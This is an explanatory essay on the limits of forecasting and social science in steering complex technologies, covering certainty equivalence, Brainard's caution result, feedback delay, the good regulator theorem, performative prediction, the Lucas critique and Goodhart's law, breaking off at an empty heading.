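# Limits of Forecasts and Social Science in Steering Complex Technology

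## Forecasting a system and steering it

A forecast of rain lets people take umbrellas, but it doesn't let them stop the rain. Governments that try to direct nuclear power, cars, medicines or artificial intelligence (AI) usually want to change what happens, yet much of what they get from experts is closer to a weather forecast: projections, surveys of specialists, computer models and studies of past behavior. How far such knowledge can guide a technology is an old question in science policy, and it quickly gets confused unless we distinguish forecasting a system from steering it.

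A forecast is a stated expectation about a future event or quantity, with or without a probability. Steering is acting on a system to move its outcome towards a chosen goal. Governments steer with policy instruments, which are things they can change directly, such as rules, taxes, subsidies, licences and test requirements. The instrument effect is how much the outcome changes because the government used the instrument. This can be very different from the total change afterwards, since other forces may have affected the outcome at the same time.

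Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, put the umbrella next to a rain dance. One official faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for the dance; another sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Both want data on rain, but only the first needs to know whether dancing causes it. Write Y for the outcome (rain), X for the decision, and π(X, Y) for the payoff. The gain from a small change in the decision is then

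dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct value of the decision, given the weather, and a good forecast of Y is enough to calculate it. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the instrument effect, which is the decision's effect on the weather. It is zero for an umbrella. A rain dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on the instrument effect, which can't be calculated from a forecast of rain.

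A forecast can improve some government decisions even when nobody knows what causes the predicted outcome. Of the patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly, who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later, too soon to benefit much from a painful operation. Kleinberg and colleagues used earlier insurance claims to predict those deaths. In their simulation, giving the operations planned for the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients averted 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirected $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, so someone still has to decide whether the benefits justify the delays.

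Decisions that need only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella, are rarer in a complex technical system. Such a system consists of a technology and the firms, users and rules around it, which react to one another. A government that regulates the system is one of its parts.

### From a forecast to an outcome

Between a forecast and a controlled outcome lie five steps. A rule that makes new cars use less fuel shows them all.

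1. Measure the present state. How much fuel do cars burn now, on real roads?
2. Forecast its course. How much will they burn in ten years if the rules stay the same?
3. Know the instrument effect. How much less will they burn because of the new rule?
4. Put the instrument into practice. A legislature has to pass the rule, an agency has to enforce it, and carmakers have to build cars that save fuel outside the test laboratory too.
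5. Cope with the system's response. A more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, puts the loss from this "rebound" at up to a third of the fuel saved.

People usually place their confidence in the forecast, but success depends on all five steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five then go right 59% of the time. A perfect forecast would raise that only to 66%, because the other four steps would be no more reliable than before. Real steps are not independent, and nobody has such precise figures for a real policy, but the arithmetic shows how a government can keep paying for better forecasts and see little change in its results.

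Calibration, the usual test of a probability forecaster, does not solve this problem. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, and anyone with enough past forecasts can check it. But someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated and does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Even a much better forecaster has shown skill at only one of the five steps.

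Sometimes people can control a technology without being able to forecast its effects. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Parson describes an extreme case, the particle accelerators then under construction at Brookhaven, near New York, and at CERN, near Geneva. A few relevant experts thought a collision of heavy nuclei might conceivably set off a process that destroyed the Earth, while others called the idea remote or impossible. There was no record of past cases. Stopping the experiments would have been easy, since only two facilities in the world could run them, but nobody could establish whether they should be stopped. The accelerators went ahead and no disaster followed, which Parson allows may show sound judgement or luck.

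### How governments came to rely on forecasts

The modern habit of asking analysts what to do began in war. In 1942 the United States Navy founded an Operations Research Group under Philip Morse, who eventually had nearly 100 analysts working on questions such as the best size for a ship convoy or the tactics of air attack. They studied past operations to improve the next ones. *Modeling for policy and technology assessment* (Kaminski, Gramelsberger and Scheer, 2023) traces how the methods of operations research spread from there into industry and then into public policy. The Navy was in an unusually good position to use them because it owned the ships, counted the losses and could order a change before the next sailing. A ministry that wants to change how a whole country uses energy has none of those advantages.

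Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with air force roots, developed systems analysis for policy problems, which they knew were harder to express mathematically. Systems analysts had to treat the effects of an action as uncertain, whereas operations researchers optimised what had already happened. Olaf Helmer and his colleagues at RAND also devised the Delphi method for questions on which there was little data. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. This keeps a loud or senior person from dominating the group, but it also tends to make opinions converge, possibly on a mistake.

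Helmer had high hopes for this kind of work. In 1967 he wrote that there was no single inevitable future but many possible ones, and that analysts could estimate their probabilities and people could, "to some extent", manipulate them. He thus paired forecasting, which estimates the probabilities, with steering, which changes them.

Researchers took this ambition further in the 1970s with computer models. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study for the Club of Rome, an international circle of industrialists and scientists, used simulation methods from Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to project the effects of continued growth in population and industry. It warned of collapse before 2100 unless policy changed drastically. The study received worldwide press coverage, and models of energy, climate and pollution multiplied. Models appeal to officials, who can use them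 to compare the results of several policies without hurting anyone. But Kaminski and colleagues point out that simulations often leave out one-off events and the unpredictability of human action, and that their neat pictures and numbers make them look more accurate than they are. Scientists who simulated the load on German intensive-care wards during the COVID-19 pandemic worried that politicians would read their results like a weather forecast.

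In the best-known environmental success of the period, the protection of the ozone layer, measurement and a workable policy instrument came before the detailed forecast. Instruments in Antarctica revealed the ozone hole there in 1985, after satellite data and models had failed to do so. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons, the suspected cause, before scientists had fully verified that they were responsible. Later models showed how bad the damage would have become without the protocol.

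### Two kinds of prediction

Daniel Sarewitz and Roger Pielke Jr (1999) argue in *Prediction in science and policy* that forecasts of complex systems carry so much authority because people confuse two uses of the word "prediction".

Physicists use predictions to test laws. They isolate a phenomenon, describe it mathematically and check whether it behaves as described. The period of a pendulum does not depend on the date or the country. When a solar eclipse occurs on the day an astronomer predicted, it confirms that gravity works the same way everywhere. If the eclipse did not occur, the theory would be in doubt.

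A prediction meant to guide a decision has to be specific. General knowledge is enough to establish that floods are more likely on flood plains than on hillsides, but an emergency manager wants to know which flood plain will flood, on what day, and how high the water will rise. The answer depends on time and place and on many interacting processes, and a model that reproduces the past may still fail when conditions change. Sarewitz and Pielke think the long success of using predictions to test scientific laws has given prestige to this newer use of prediction, though hardly anyone had evaluated its usefulness to society.

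Engineering adds to the confusion between forecasting and steering. Aerospace engineers predict the orbits of their satellites very well, but they also build the satellites and choose the launch. As the philosopher Mario Bunge remarked of such forecasts, the engineers are controlling the future more than predicting it. An industry regulator does not have that kind of control over the firms it oversees.

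Politicians and scientists can both benefit when forecasting a system is confused with steering it. A politician who funds research into prediction can present the funding as action while putting off an unpopular choice, and the scientists get grants. By 1998, the United States Congress had appropriated more than $13 billion for its Global Change Research Program. Scientists came to understand the climate considerably better, but the political controversy did not ease. Funding prediction can also leave less money for monitoring, which is the only way to find out whether a policy is working.

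Better prediction may not be necessary. Decades of work failed to make earthquakes predictable, yet engineers and planners have cut the losses through building design, land-use rules and emergency preparation. They could do so because they knew what these measures would achieve. A stronger frame, for example, keeps a building up whenever the earthquake comes. Sarewitz and Pielke accept that short-term forecasts of floods and hurricanes have helped emergency managers, but they found that prediction had rarely helped to settle policy debates on acid rain, energy supply, nuclear waste and climate change. They based this finding on examples rather than a systematic count of cases, and they acknowledge that few evaluations existed. It is therefore a good reason to ask what a given forecast is for, but it does not measure how often forecasts fail to help.

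### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that accepts the limits of prediction must still decide when to control a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when it is still easy to change, nobody can know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, and those who profit from it defend it. Debates on AI rules involve a similar problem called the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.

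Collingridge meant the dilemma as an argument for choosing technologies that are easy to correct, though writers often cite it as a reason for despair. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, to prefer projects with low fixed costs, and to ask in advance what it would cost to correct a mistake. He treated large units, long lead times, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A mistake in a small, cheap and replaceable system does limited damage, so the forecast matters less, but such a system lacks the economies of scale of a large one. Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence against stronger interests.

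The dilemma is also less absolute than its wording suggests. Parson reviewed about forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks and found many under reasonable control. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways. An unfamiliar engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they acted, but they did catch up. Knowledge of the risks in civil aviation and nuclear power was poor, because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but control was strong enough to compensate. A few competent operators ran the systems, engineers built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

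Parson's inclusion of nuclear power will not convince everybody. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved problems.

In his account, regulation is harder when the harm works through a mechanism nobody had suspected, when it depends on how people choose to use a versatile product, or when a single name covers a changing collection of methods and uses. He puts AI in the last group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. In such cases, a regulator has trouble both foreseeing the harm and writing a rule that targets it, and waiting does not reliably solve either problem.

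### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

If experts can supply only part of what steering requires, someone has to define where their part ends. The best-known formula for this, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research for governments but does none of its own. It may describe what will probably happen and what various policies would do, but it leaves the choice among them to others.

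The division grew out of a political dispute. During the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, one of the IPCC's working groups openly debated policy alternatives. Several developing countries distrusted a body in which most participants came from rich countries, and they did not want states to negotiate a climate treaty there. In 1990 a separate negotiating committee took over that task, and the IPCC came to present itself more firmly as a scientific body. In Vienna, the IPCC (1998) approved written principles for its work. Under a later statement of its mandate on the IPCC website, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy" while dealing objectively with the relevant facts. By 2013 the panel was describing its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

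The line between informing policy and prescribing it has been hard to hold. The climate treaty commits states to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate, but measurements alone can't settle what counts as dangerous. For the 2001 assessment, IPCC authors drew a chart, soon nicknamed the "burning embers", whose colours deepened as the risks grew with temperature. Martin Mahony reports in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that a reviewer for the American government thought the chart came far too close to prescribing policy, while others thought it placed the onset of danger too late. When IPCC authors revised the chapter for the next report, a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2°C limit, which was gaining political support, while an American reviewer found the whole chapter too normative. Mahony concludes that scientists and governments have to renegotiate the boundary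 every time the politics shift.

Caution also has drawbacks. The panel's 2007 report left out the more extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were so uncertain, and Michael Oppenheimer and other climate researchers complained that this did policymakers a disservice. Someone responsible for a coastal city would surely want to know about a possible rise of seven metres, however unlikely it is according to the best models.

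## Why knowing what will happen differs from knowing what an action will do

Coastal planners who learn that the sea may rise by seven metres still don't know how much water a given wall would hold back. Economists and engineers have studied how well people can control a system when they don't know exactly what their actions will do. In their models, a better forecast often does little to make up for that uncertainty.

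### Predictors and levers

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle back up won't stop the storm. The mistake of treating a predictor as a cause is harder to spot in data about firms. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 careful firms and 100 careless ones. Each year, 5% of the careful firms and 25% of the careless ones have a serious accident. Ninety of the careful firms and ten of the careless ones hold a safety certificate, which has no effect on anything. The regulator's records show accidents at 7% of the firms with a certificate and 23% of the firms without. A law requiring every firm to hold a certificate would leave the overall accident rate unchanged at 15% a year, even though the law would look promising based on those records.

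The certificate predicted accidents well because careful firms were more likely to get one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes prediction from intervention. P(accident | certificate) is the chance of an accident at a firm observed to hold a certificate, here 7%. P(accident | do(certificate)) is the chance if certificates are given to firms regardless of what they are like, here 15%. More data of the same kind would not help a regulator estimate the second probability, since records on a million such firms would still give 7% for those with a certificate and 23% for those without. An insurer could still use those records to set premiums profitably.

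Statistical methods that forecast well can mislead officials about what a policy will do. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a model with two variables, whose estimated coefficients are 1 ± 0.001 and 4 ± 10. Because the second estimate is so noisy, shrinking it, perhaps to zero, may give the most accurate forecast. Machine-learning methods routinely do this by penalising large coefficients, and they set the size of the penalty by testing forecasts on data held back from the fitting. But the second variable may be the one a government can change. A zero coefficient means only that the variable was not worth using for the forecast, and it is not evidence that the policy does nothing.

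Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like whether to carry an umbrella "prediction policy problems". Their examples include deciding which restaurants to inspect, which borrowers to trust and which arrested people to hold in jail until trial. In the jail case, a judge has to guess who would commit a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that using an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also lowering the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They also found that judges seem to react to noise as if it were information. A forecast is enough here because nobody doubts the immediate effect of detention, which is that someone in jail can't commit a burglary elsewhere.

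In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on such uses of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in each field. They see this as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, but do not say that governments should expand the programmes.

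Few decisions depend as fully on a forecast as the one about jail. In the study of hip and knee replacements, Kleinberg and colleagues left out the 1.4% of patients who died in the first month, possibly because of the operation. They did so because they wanted to forecast how long patients would live, not measure the effect of surgery. They also checked records of earlier treatment for joint pain and found no sign that the patients most likely to die had the most to gain from surgery. Similarly, a good forecast can help a health department find the dirtiest kitchens, but inspecting them may do less good than inspecting an average restaurant whose owner is more willing to listen.

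Confusing a forecast with the effect of an action can be deadly in medicine. Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients with a certain tumour die within two years, and doctors stop treating them. The patients now die within one year, but the prediction still holds, so nobody notices that the treatment was prolonging their lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends that hospitals evaluate how such a model changes treatment and patients' health before they evaluate how well it predicts.

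### Acting on the best forecast

Now suppose a planner has an instrument that works reliably and is unsure only about the future. Let g be the gap that will open between the outcome and the goal if nobody acts. Let x be the dose of the instrument, and let each unit of x close exactly one unit of the gap. The loss is the square of whatever gap remains, so an error of 6 is four times as bad as an error of 3. The forecasters expect g to be 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected loss is then

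E[(g − x)²] = (10 − x)² + 9

The planner can make the first term zero by choosing x = 10 but cannot change the 9. A planner who was certain that the gap would be 10 would choose the same dose, so uncertainty about the future makes the result worse without changing the decision.

Economists use the term certainty equivalence when a planner can make the best decision by acting as if every uncertain quantity will equal its average. Herbert Simon proved a version in 1956 for a planner who makes a series of decisions, and the Dutch economist Henri Theil generalised it. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, applied it only to the first step of a long plan, so later steps can depend on what the planner has learned by then. Theil later described the method, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, as "first maximize as if there is no uncertainty"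 and then replace the unknown quantities with their expected values.

A government that can rely on this result can have one office forecast population growth or oil prices without knowing the government's goals, and another choose the policy from the average forecast without asking how reliable it is. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online lesson in economic modelling, includes a numerical check. As the standard deviation of the random shocks in a simple model rises from 0 to 3, the best response to any given state of the system stays the same, while the loss rises with the square of the standard deviation. The San Francisco Fed's *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy* applies the idea to the unemployment rate below which inflation starts to rise. A central bank that follows certainty equivalence acts the same way whether it thinks this rate is between 4% and 5% or is sure that it is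 4.5%.

If certainty equivalence holds, better forecasts bring their full benefit. In the example above, a perfect forecast would remove the whole remaining loss of 9. But the conditions are strict, and Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, names two of them: a quadratic payoff, such as the squared gap above, and a linear relation between instruments and results. Without them, certainty equivalence holds only approximately, and only if the functions are smooth. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, point out that Simon's and Theil's planner also has no doubts about the model, apart from random shocks that follow a bell curve.

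The first condition does not hold for flood walls. If a river is equally likely to crest at two metres or four, the average crest is three metres, and a three-metre wall would fail half the time. The city should probably build a four-metre wall, but it can work this out only if forecasters report the range as well as the average.

### When the dose is uncertain

The American economist William Brainard dropped the assumption that the planner knows what the instrument will do. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy then differs significantly from the best policy under certainty. The result is easiest to see if we take away all uncertainty about the future. The gap is 10, and the planner knows it. Each unit of the instrument closes b units of the gap, where b is 1 on average and has a standard deviation of s. A dose of x leaves a gap of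 10 − bx, so the expected loss is

E[(10 − bx)²] = (10 − x)² + s²x²

The first term shrinks as the dose approaches 10, but the second grows with the dose. The planner now creates uncertainty by acting, and the only way to avoid it altogether is to do nothing. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best compromise,

x = 10/(1 + s²)

At this dose the expected loss is 100 × s²/(1 + s²). Doing nothing leaves a loss of 100, so the best possible decision leaves a fraction s²/(1 + s²) of the original loss.

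| s | Best dose | Loss remaining at the best dose | Loss remaining at a dose of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 400% |

With s at 0.5, a planner who ignores the uncertainty and gives the full dose does only a little worse than one who gives the best dose. With s at 2, the best dose removes just a fifth of the loss, and the full dose leaves four times the loss of doing nothing. An s of 2 is a lot of uncertainty, since the instrument would push the outcome the wrong way about 31% of the time if b follows a bell curve. But officials writing the first rules for a new technology may well be unsure whether a rule will help or hurt.

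All of these losses occur even with a perfect forecast of the gap. Suppose the planner is also unsure about the gap, with the same standard deviation of 3 as before, and the two uncertainties are independent. Learning the exact gap in advance then reduces the expected loss by 9/(1 + s²). The reduction is 9 if the instrument is perfectly reliable. If s is 2, it is only 1.8 out of a total loss of 89, because the planner has to use the instrument so gently that a more precise target helps little. Cutting s from 2 to 1 would reduce the loss by 30, so in this example a government that can afford only one study should study the instrument.

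Central bankers know Brainard's result as an argument for caution. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) credits the result's popularity to a book by the economist and former central banker Alan Blinder. The paper also quotes Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, who said "in a dark room you move with tiny steps" when explaining a decision in March 2019.

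However, uncertainty sometimes calls for stronger policy rather than caution. Brainard's paper includes such cases, which can occur when the instrument's effect is correlated with the shock that opened the gap. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, found that uncertainty about the instrument favours weaker policy, while uncertainty about how the system itself moves over time favours stronger policy. For instance, a central bank has reason to act hard and early if inflation may persist by itself.

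Caution can also backfire when people expect it. Dupraz and colleagues model a central bank that is unsure what a cut in interest rates will do, and so plans to cut by less than it would if it were certain. The public foresees both the downturn and the small response, so it expects lower inflation. This pushes inflation down further and forces the bank to cut again. The bank ends up cutting by the full amount, yet inflation is further from the target than if the bank had ignored its doubts. If the bank had planned half the full response, inflation would miss the target by the whole size of the original shock. This is an example of the economist Robert Lucas's general warning that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

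### Steering by feedback

A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature and turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

Feedback also avoids much of Brainard's problem. Suppose b is unknown but fixed, and nothing else affects the gap. A planner who tries a dose of 2 and sees the gap shrink from 10 to 9 learns that b is 0.5 and that another 18 units will close the rest. Repeated correction works even if b takes a new random value each time. If s is 0.5 and the planner fits the dose to the remaining gap in each round, the expected loss falls to 20% of its original value after one round, 4% after two and less than 1% after three. If s is 2, reducing the expected loss to a tenth of its original value takes about ten rounds.

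Johnson (2009), in *Policy, design and management*, thinks that policy for large social and technical systems has to work by repeated adjustment, because open-ended prediction of such systems is almost impossible. He compares a government to a captain who wants to hit an enemy ship with a cannon. The captain can calculate the shot in calm water, but has to keep adjusting in a storm, with the price of powder changing and a wheel off the gun carriage. Engineers who build control systems can often predict that a whole series of adjustments will reach the target, though they do not predict that any single one will. Johnson knew of no experiment that had tested such a series on a complex system.

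Even a thermostat depends on some knowledge of the instrument effect, because somebody had to know that heaters make rooms warmer. If an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, the room gets colder and the air conditioner keeps running. Feedback also requires a way to measure the outcome and a chance to correct the first error. The accident feared at the Brookhaven accelerator would have left no such chance, so feedback could not address it.

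Delay can make feedback fail even when all this is in place. People using a shower with slow pipes often turn the tap too far one way and then too far the other. Suppose an official tries to close the whole gap every month but works from the previous month's figures. If the gap has stood at 10 for two months, it then runs 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and keeps repeating that cycle. If the official corrects only half the reported gap each time, the swings die out, so caution helps here too, even though the official knows exactly what the instrument does.

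Delay does more damage when the quantity is growing. Let D be the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment a correction takes effect. It includes gathering evidence, passing a rule and waiting for firms to comply. Let T be the quantity's doubling time. During the delay the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(D/T)

If a regulator takes two years to respond, a problem that doubles every ten years grows by 15% in that time, and the regulator can usually catch up. A problem that doubles every six months grows 16-fold. One that doubles every four months, a pace people now discuss for some AI abilities, grows 64-fold. Halving the delay to one year reduces each growth factor to its square root, so 64-fold becomes 8-fold. For a fast-growing problem, a government may therefore gain more by preparing a rule in advance than by making the rule slightly better.

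A regulator who can't shorten the delay can act sooner. If the delay lasts three doubling times and the correction stops growth as soon as it takes effect, the regulator has to act before the quantity reaches 125 to keep it below 1,000. This requires a forecast only over the length of the delay, but that forecast has to be accurate. If the regulator assumes a doubling time of six months and it turns out to be four, the quantity after a two-year delay will be four times as large as expected.

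### What the good regulator theorem proves

Some regulators act before an error occurs. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, uses a cow as an example. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is feedback, which starts only after the blood has cooled. But when an icy wind blows on the cow, nerves in its skin sense the cold, and its body starts to produce heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call feedback primitive because it can never remove all variation. A regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can in principle be perfect.

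Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system has one fixed response to each event in the system. In their setup, a fixed rule determines the outcome from the event and the regulator's response. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. People often cite the theorem as proof that nobody can control a system without a model of it, which is a broader claim than the one Conant and Ashby proved.

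To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event in two different ways, and these led to different outcomes. By using one response more often and the other less, it could make the more common outcome even more common. The outcomes would then be less scattered, so the original regulator was not optimal. Every response that an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator always uses the same response for that event.

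A "model" in this theorem is just that list of fixed responses. "Heater on below 20 degrees, off above" counts as a model of a room. The response may even be the same for every event, as with a building frame strong enough for any earthquake. The proof does not show that a regulator needs a scientific theory or computer simulation of the system, although Conant and Ashby encouraged such readings with their title and their claim that model-making was now "compulsory". They acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but are more complicated than necessary.

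The theorem doesn't work in reverse either, since someone can have an excellent model of a hurricane and no means of changing its course. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result. A faulty heater that holds a room at a steady 5 degrees achieves the lowest possible entropy, but the room is too cold.

For a government, Conant and Ashby's crucial assumption is ψ, which fixes the outcome of every response to every event before the proof starts. They therefore take the effect of the policy instrument as given, while Brainard's planner does not know it. They also assume that events in the system keep occurring with the same frequencies, or with frequencies that change only slowly. A room meets that condition fairly well, but firms may not, because they can find out how their regulator responds and change what they do.

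## Forecasts and rules that change the behaviour they describe

A forecast is performative if its publication or use changes the outcome it describes. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another road, and the jam may never form. Unlike the weather, banks, voters and regulated industries also react to forecasts.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on any forecast published with enough authority and reach, and their actions would make it wrong. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he believed the same difficulty affected all predictions about the social world.

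A forecast can also make itself true. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to take out their money, the bank can't turn its loans into cash fast enough, and it fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose depositors trust a forecasting agency so much that the chance of a run on a bank equals the chance the agency publishes. If the agency publishes 5% for each of 1,000 banks, there will be about 50 runs, and if it publishes 50%, there will be about 500. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared them with outcomes would find nothing wrong with either, even though the second leads to ten times as many runs.

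In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public forecast could still be correct after people reacted to it.

Let p be the published chance of some harm, such as an epidemic, and let R(p) be the chance of the harm once people have reacted. A correct public forecast is one for which R(p) = p. Suppose people take more precautions when they hear a higher number, so that

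R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the forecaster publishes 0%, nobody takes precautions and the chance is 80%, so the forecast is too low. If the forecaster publishes 100%, the chance falls to 20%, so the forecast is too high. Because R has no jumps, the forecast must be exactly right at some point as p rises from 0% to 100%. Here that point is 50%. The same argument works for any R without jumps, because a chance cannot be below 0% or above 100%.

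This proves that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. One way is to keep publishing the rate observed last time. A forecaster who starts at 80% sees the harm in 32% of cases, publishes 32%, sees it in 61%, publishes 61%, sees it in 44%, and approaches 50%. This works because each change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the outcome. If R(p) were 1 − p, the forecaster would alternate between 80% and 20% forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar theorem for computer models that a company keeps refitting to new data. Under certain conditions, the model settles down if people react weakly enough to it.

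### The Lucas critique

People react to policies as well as to forecasts. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued against using large statistical models of the economy to choose policies. He praised the models' short-term forecasts, but argued that, in principle, simulations with them gave "no useful information" about the effects of a different policy.

His best-known target was the Phillips curve, named after the economist A. W. Phillips, who found in 1958 that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. The models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. To see what can go wrong, suppose that

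unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percentage points. Firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected, because wages agreed in advance are then cheap. Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for years, while actual inflation has varied between 0% and 4%. The records show 6% unemployment in years without inflation and 4% unemployment in years with 4% inflation. An economist could use this pattern to forecast unemployment very well.

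Now the government decides to hold inflation at 4% to bring unemployment down from 5% to 4%. This works until workers come to expect 4% inflation and ask for wages to match. Unemployment then returns to 5%, but the higher inflation remains. If people foresaw the policy from the start, unemployment wouldn't fall even briefly. *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness* (Humphrey, 1986) traces how economists moved from the original trade-off to this more extreme view.

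Lucas wrote the general problem as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people and firms behave. Modellers estimated θ from past data and then calculated what would happen under various policies x. But the past data came from decisions people made while expecting the old policy. When the policy changes, their expectations change, and they behave differently, so θ changes too.

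Forecasters can still do well when θ drifts. Lucas noticed that they rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted new forecasts by the average of their recent errors. These habits kept the next forecast close to the truth but did not help predict where the economy would end up after years of a new policy. A good record in short-term forecasting was therefore no evidence that the models could compare policies.

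American experience in the 1970s seemed to confirm the critique. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute cites the economist Peter Ireland's view that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) tried to exploit the Phillips curve and got higher inflation and higher unemployment. Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chairman, told senators in 1981 that the country had tried to get full employment by accepting a little more inflation and "found out that doesn't work". However, oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s, and many Keynesian economists thought changes in expectations explained little of what happened.

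The Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in October 1979 offered a more direct test. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found little evidence that the change in policy had directly altered the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it had directly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Bond traders can revise their expectations within hours, while wage agreements may last for years. This fits Lucas's own remark that people would usually adapt slowly. An old model may remain useful for some time after a policy change, but a government can't tell from the model's past accuracy how long that will be.

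### Goodhart's law

Central banks had a similar experience with the money supply. In the early 1970s many set targets for its growth, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had until then had the most stable relation to national income. In Britain, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1970 work with Andrew Crockett initially suggested that this relation was quite stable, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018).

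By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation. Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

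Lucas gave a theoretical reason for one kind of breakdown, in which people change their decisions because they expect a different policy. This can happen without anyone cheating or even knowing about a target. The workers in the example above just want their wages to keep up with prices. Goodhart's law is a looser generalisation that covers more cases, including changes in the authorities' behaviour. Goodhart notes that officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate. A modeller can try to address Lucas's problem by working out what people will expect under the new policy, but that won't stop an inspector from accepting false returns.

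People now apply Goodhart's name so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous, according to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Still, Goodhart's law doesn't cover every performative forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that predicts success at school partly from the number of books in a child's home. Goodhart's law applies here because parents who find this out can buy books, which makes the number a worse predictor. Drivers who crowd onto a recommended road also make the forecast less accurate, but they aren't manipulating anything.

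### Perdomo's theorem

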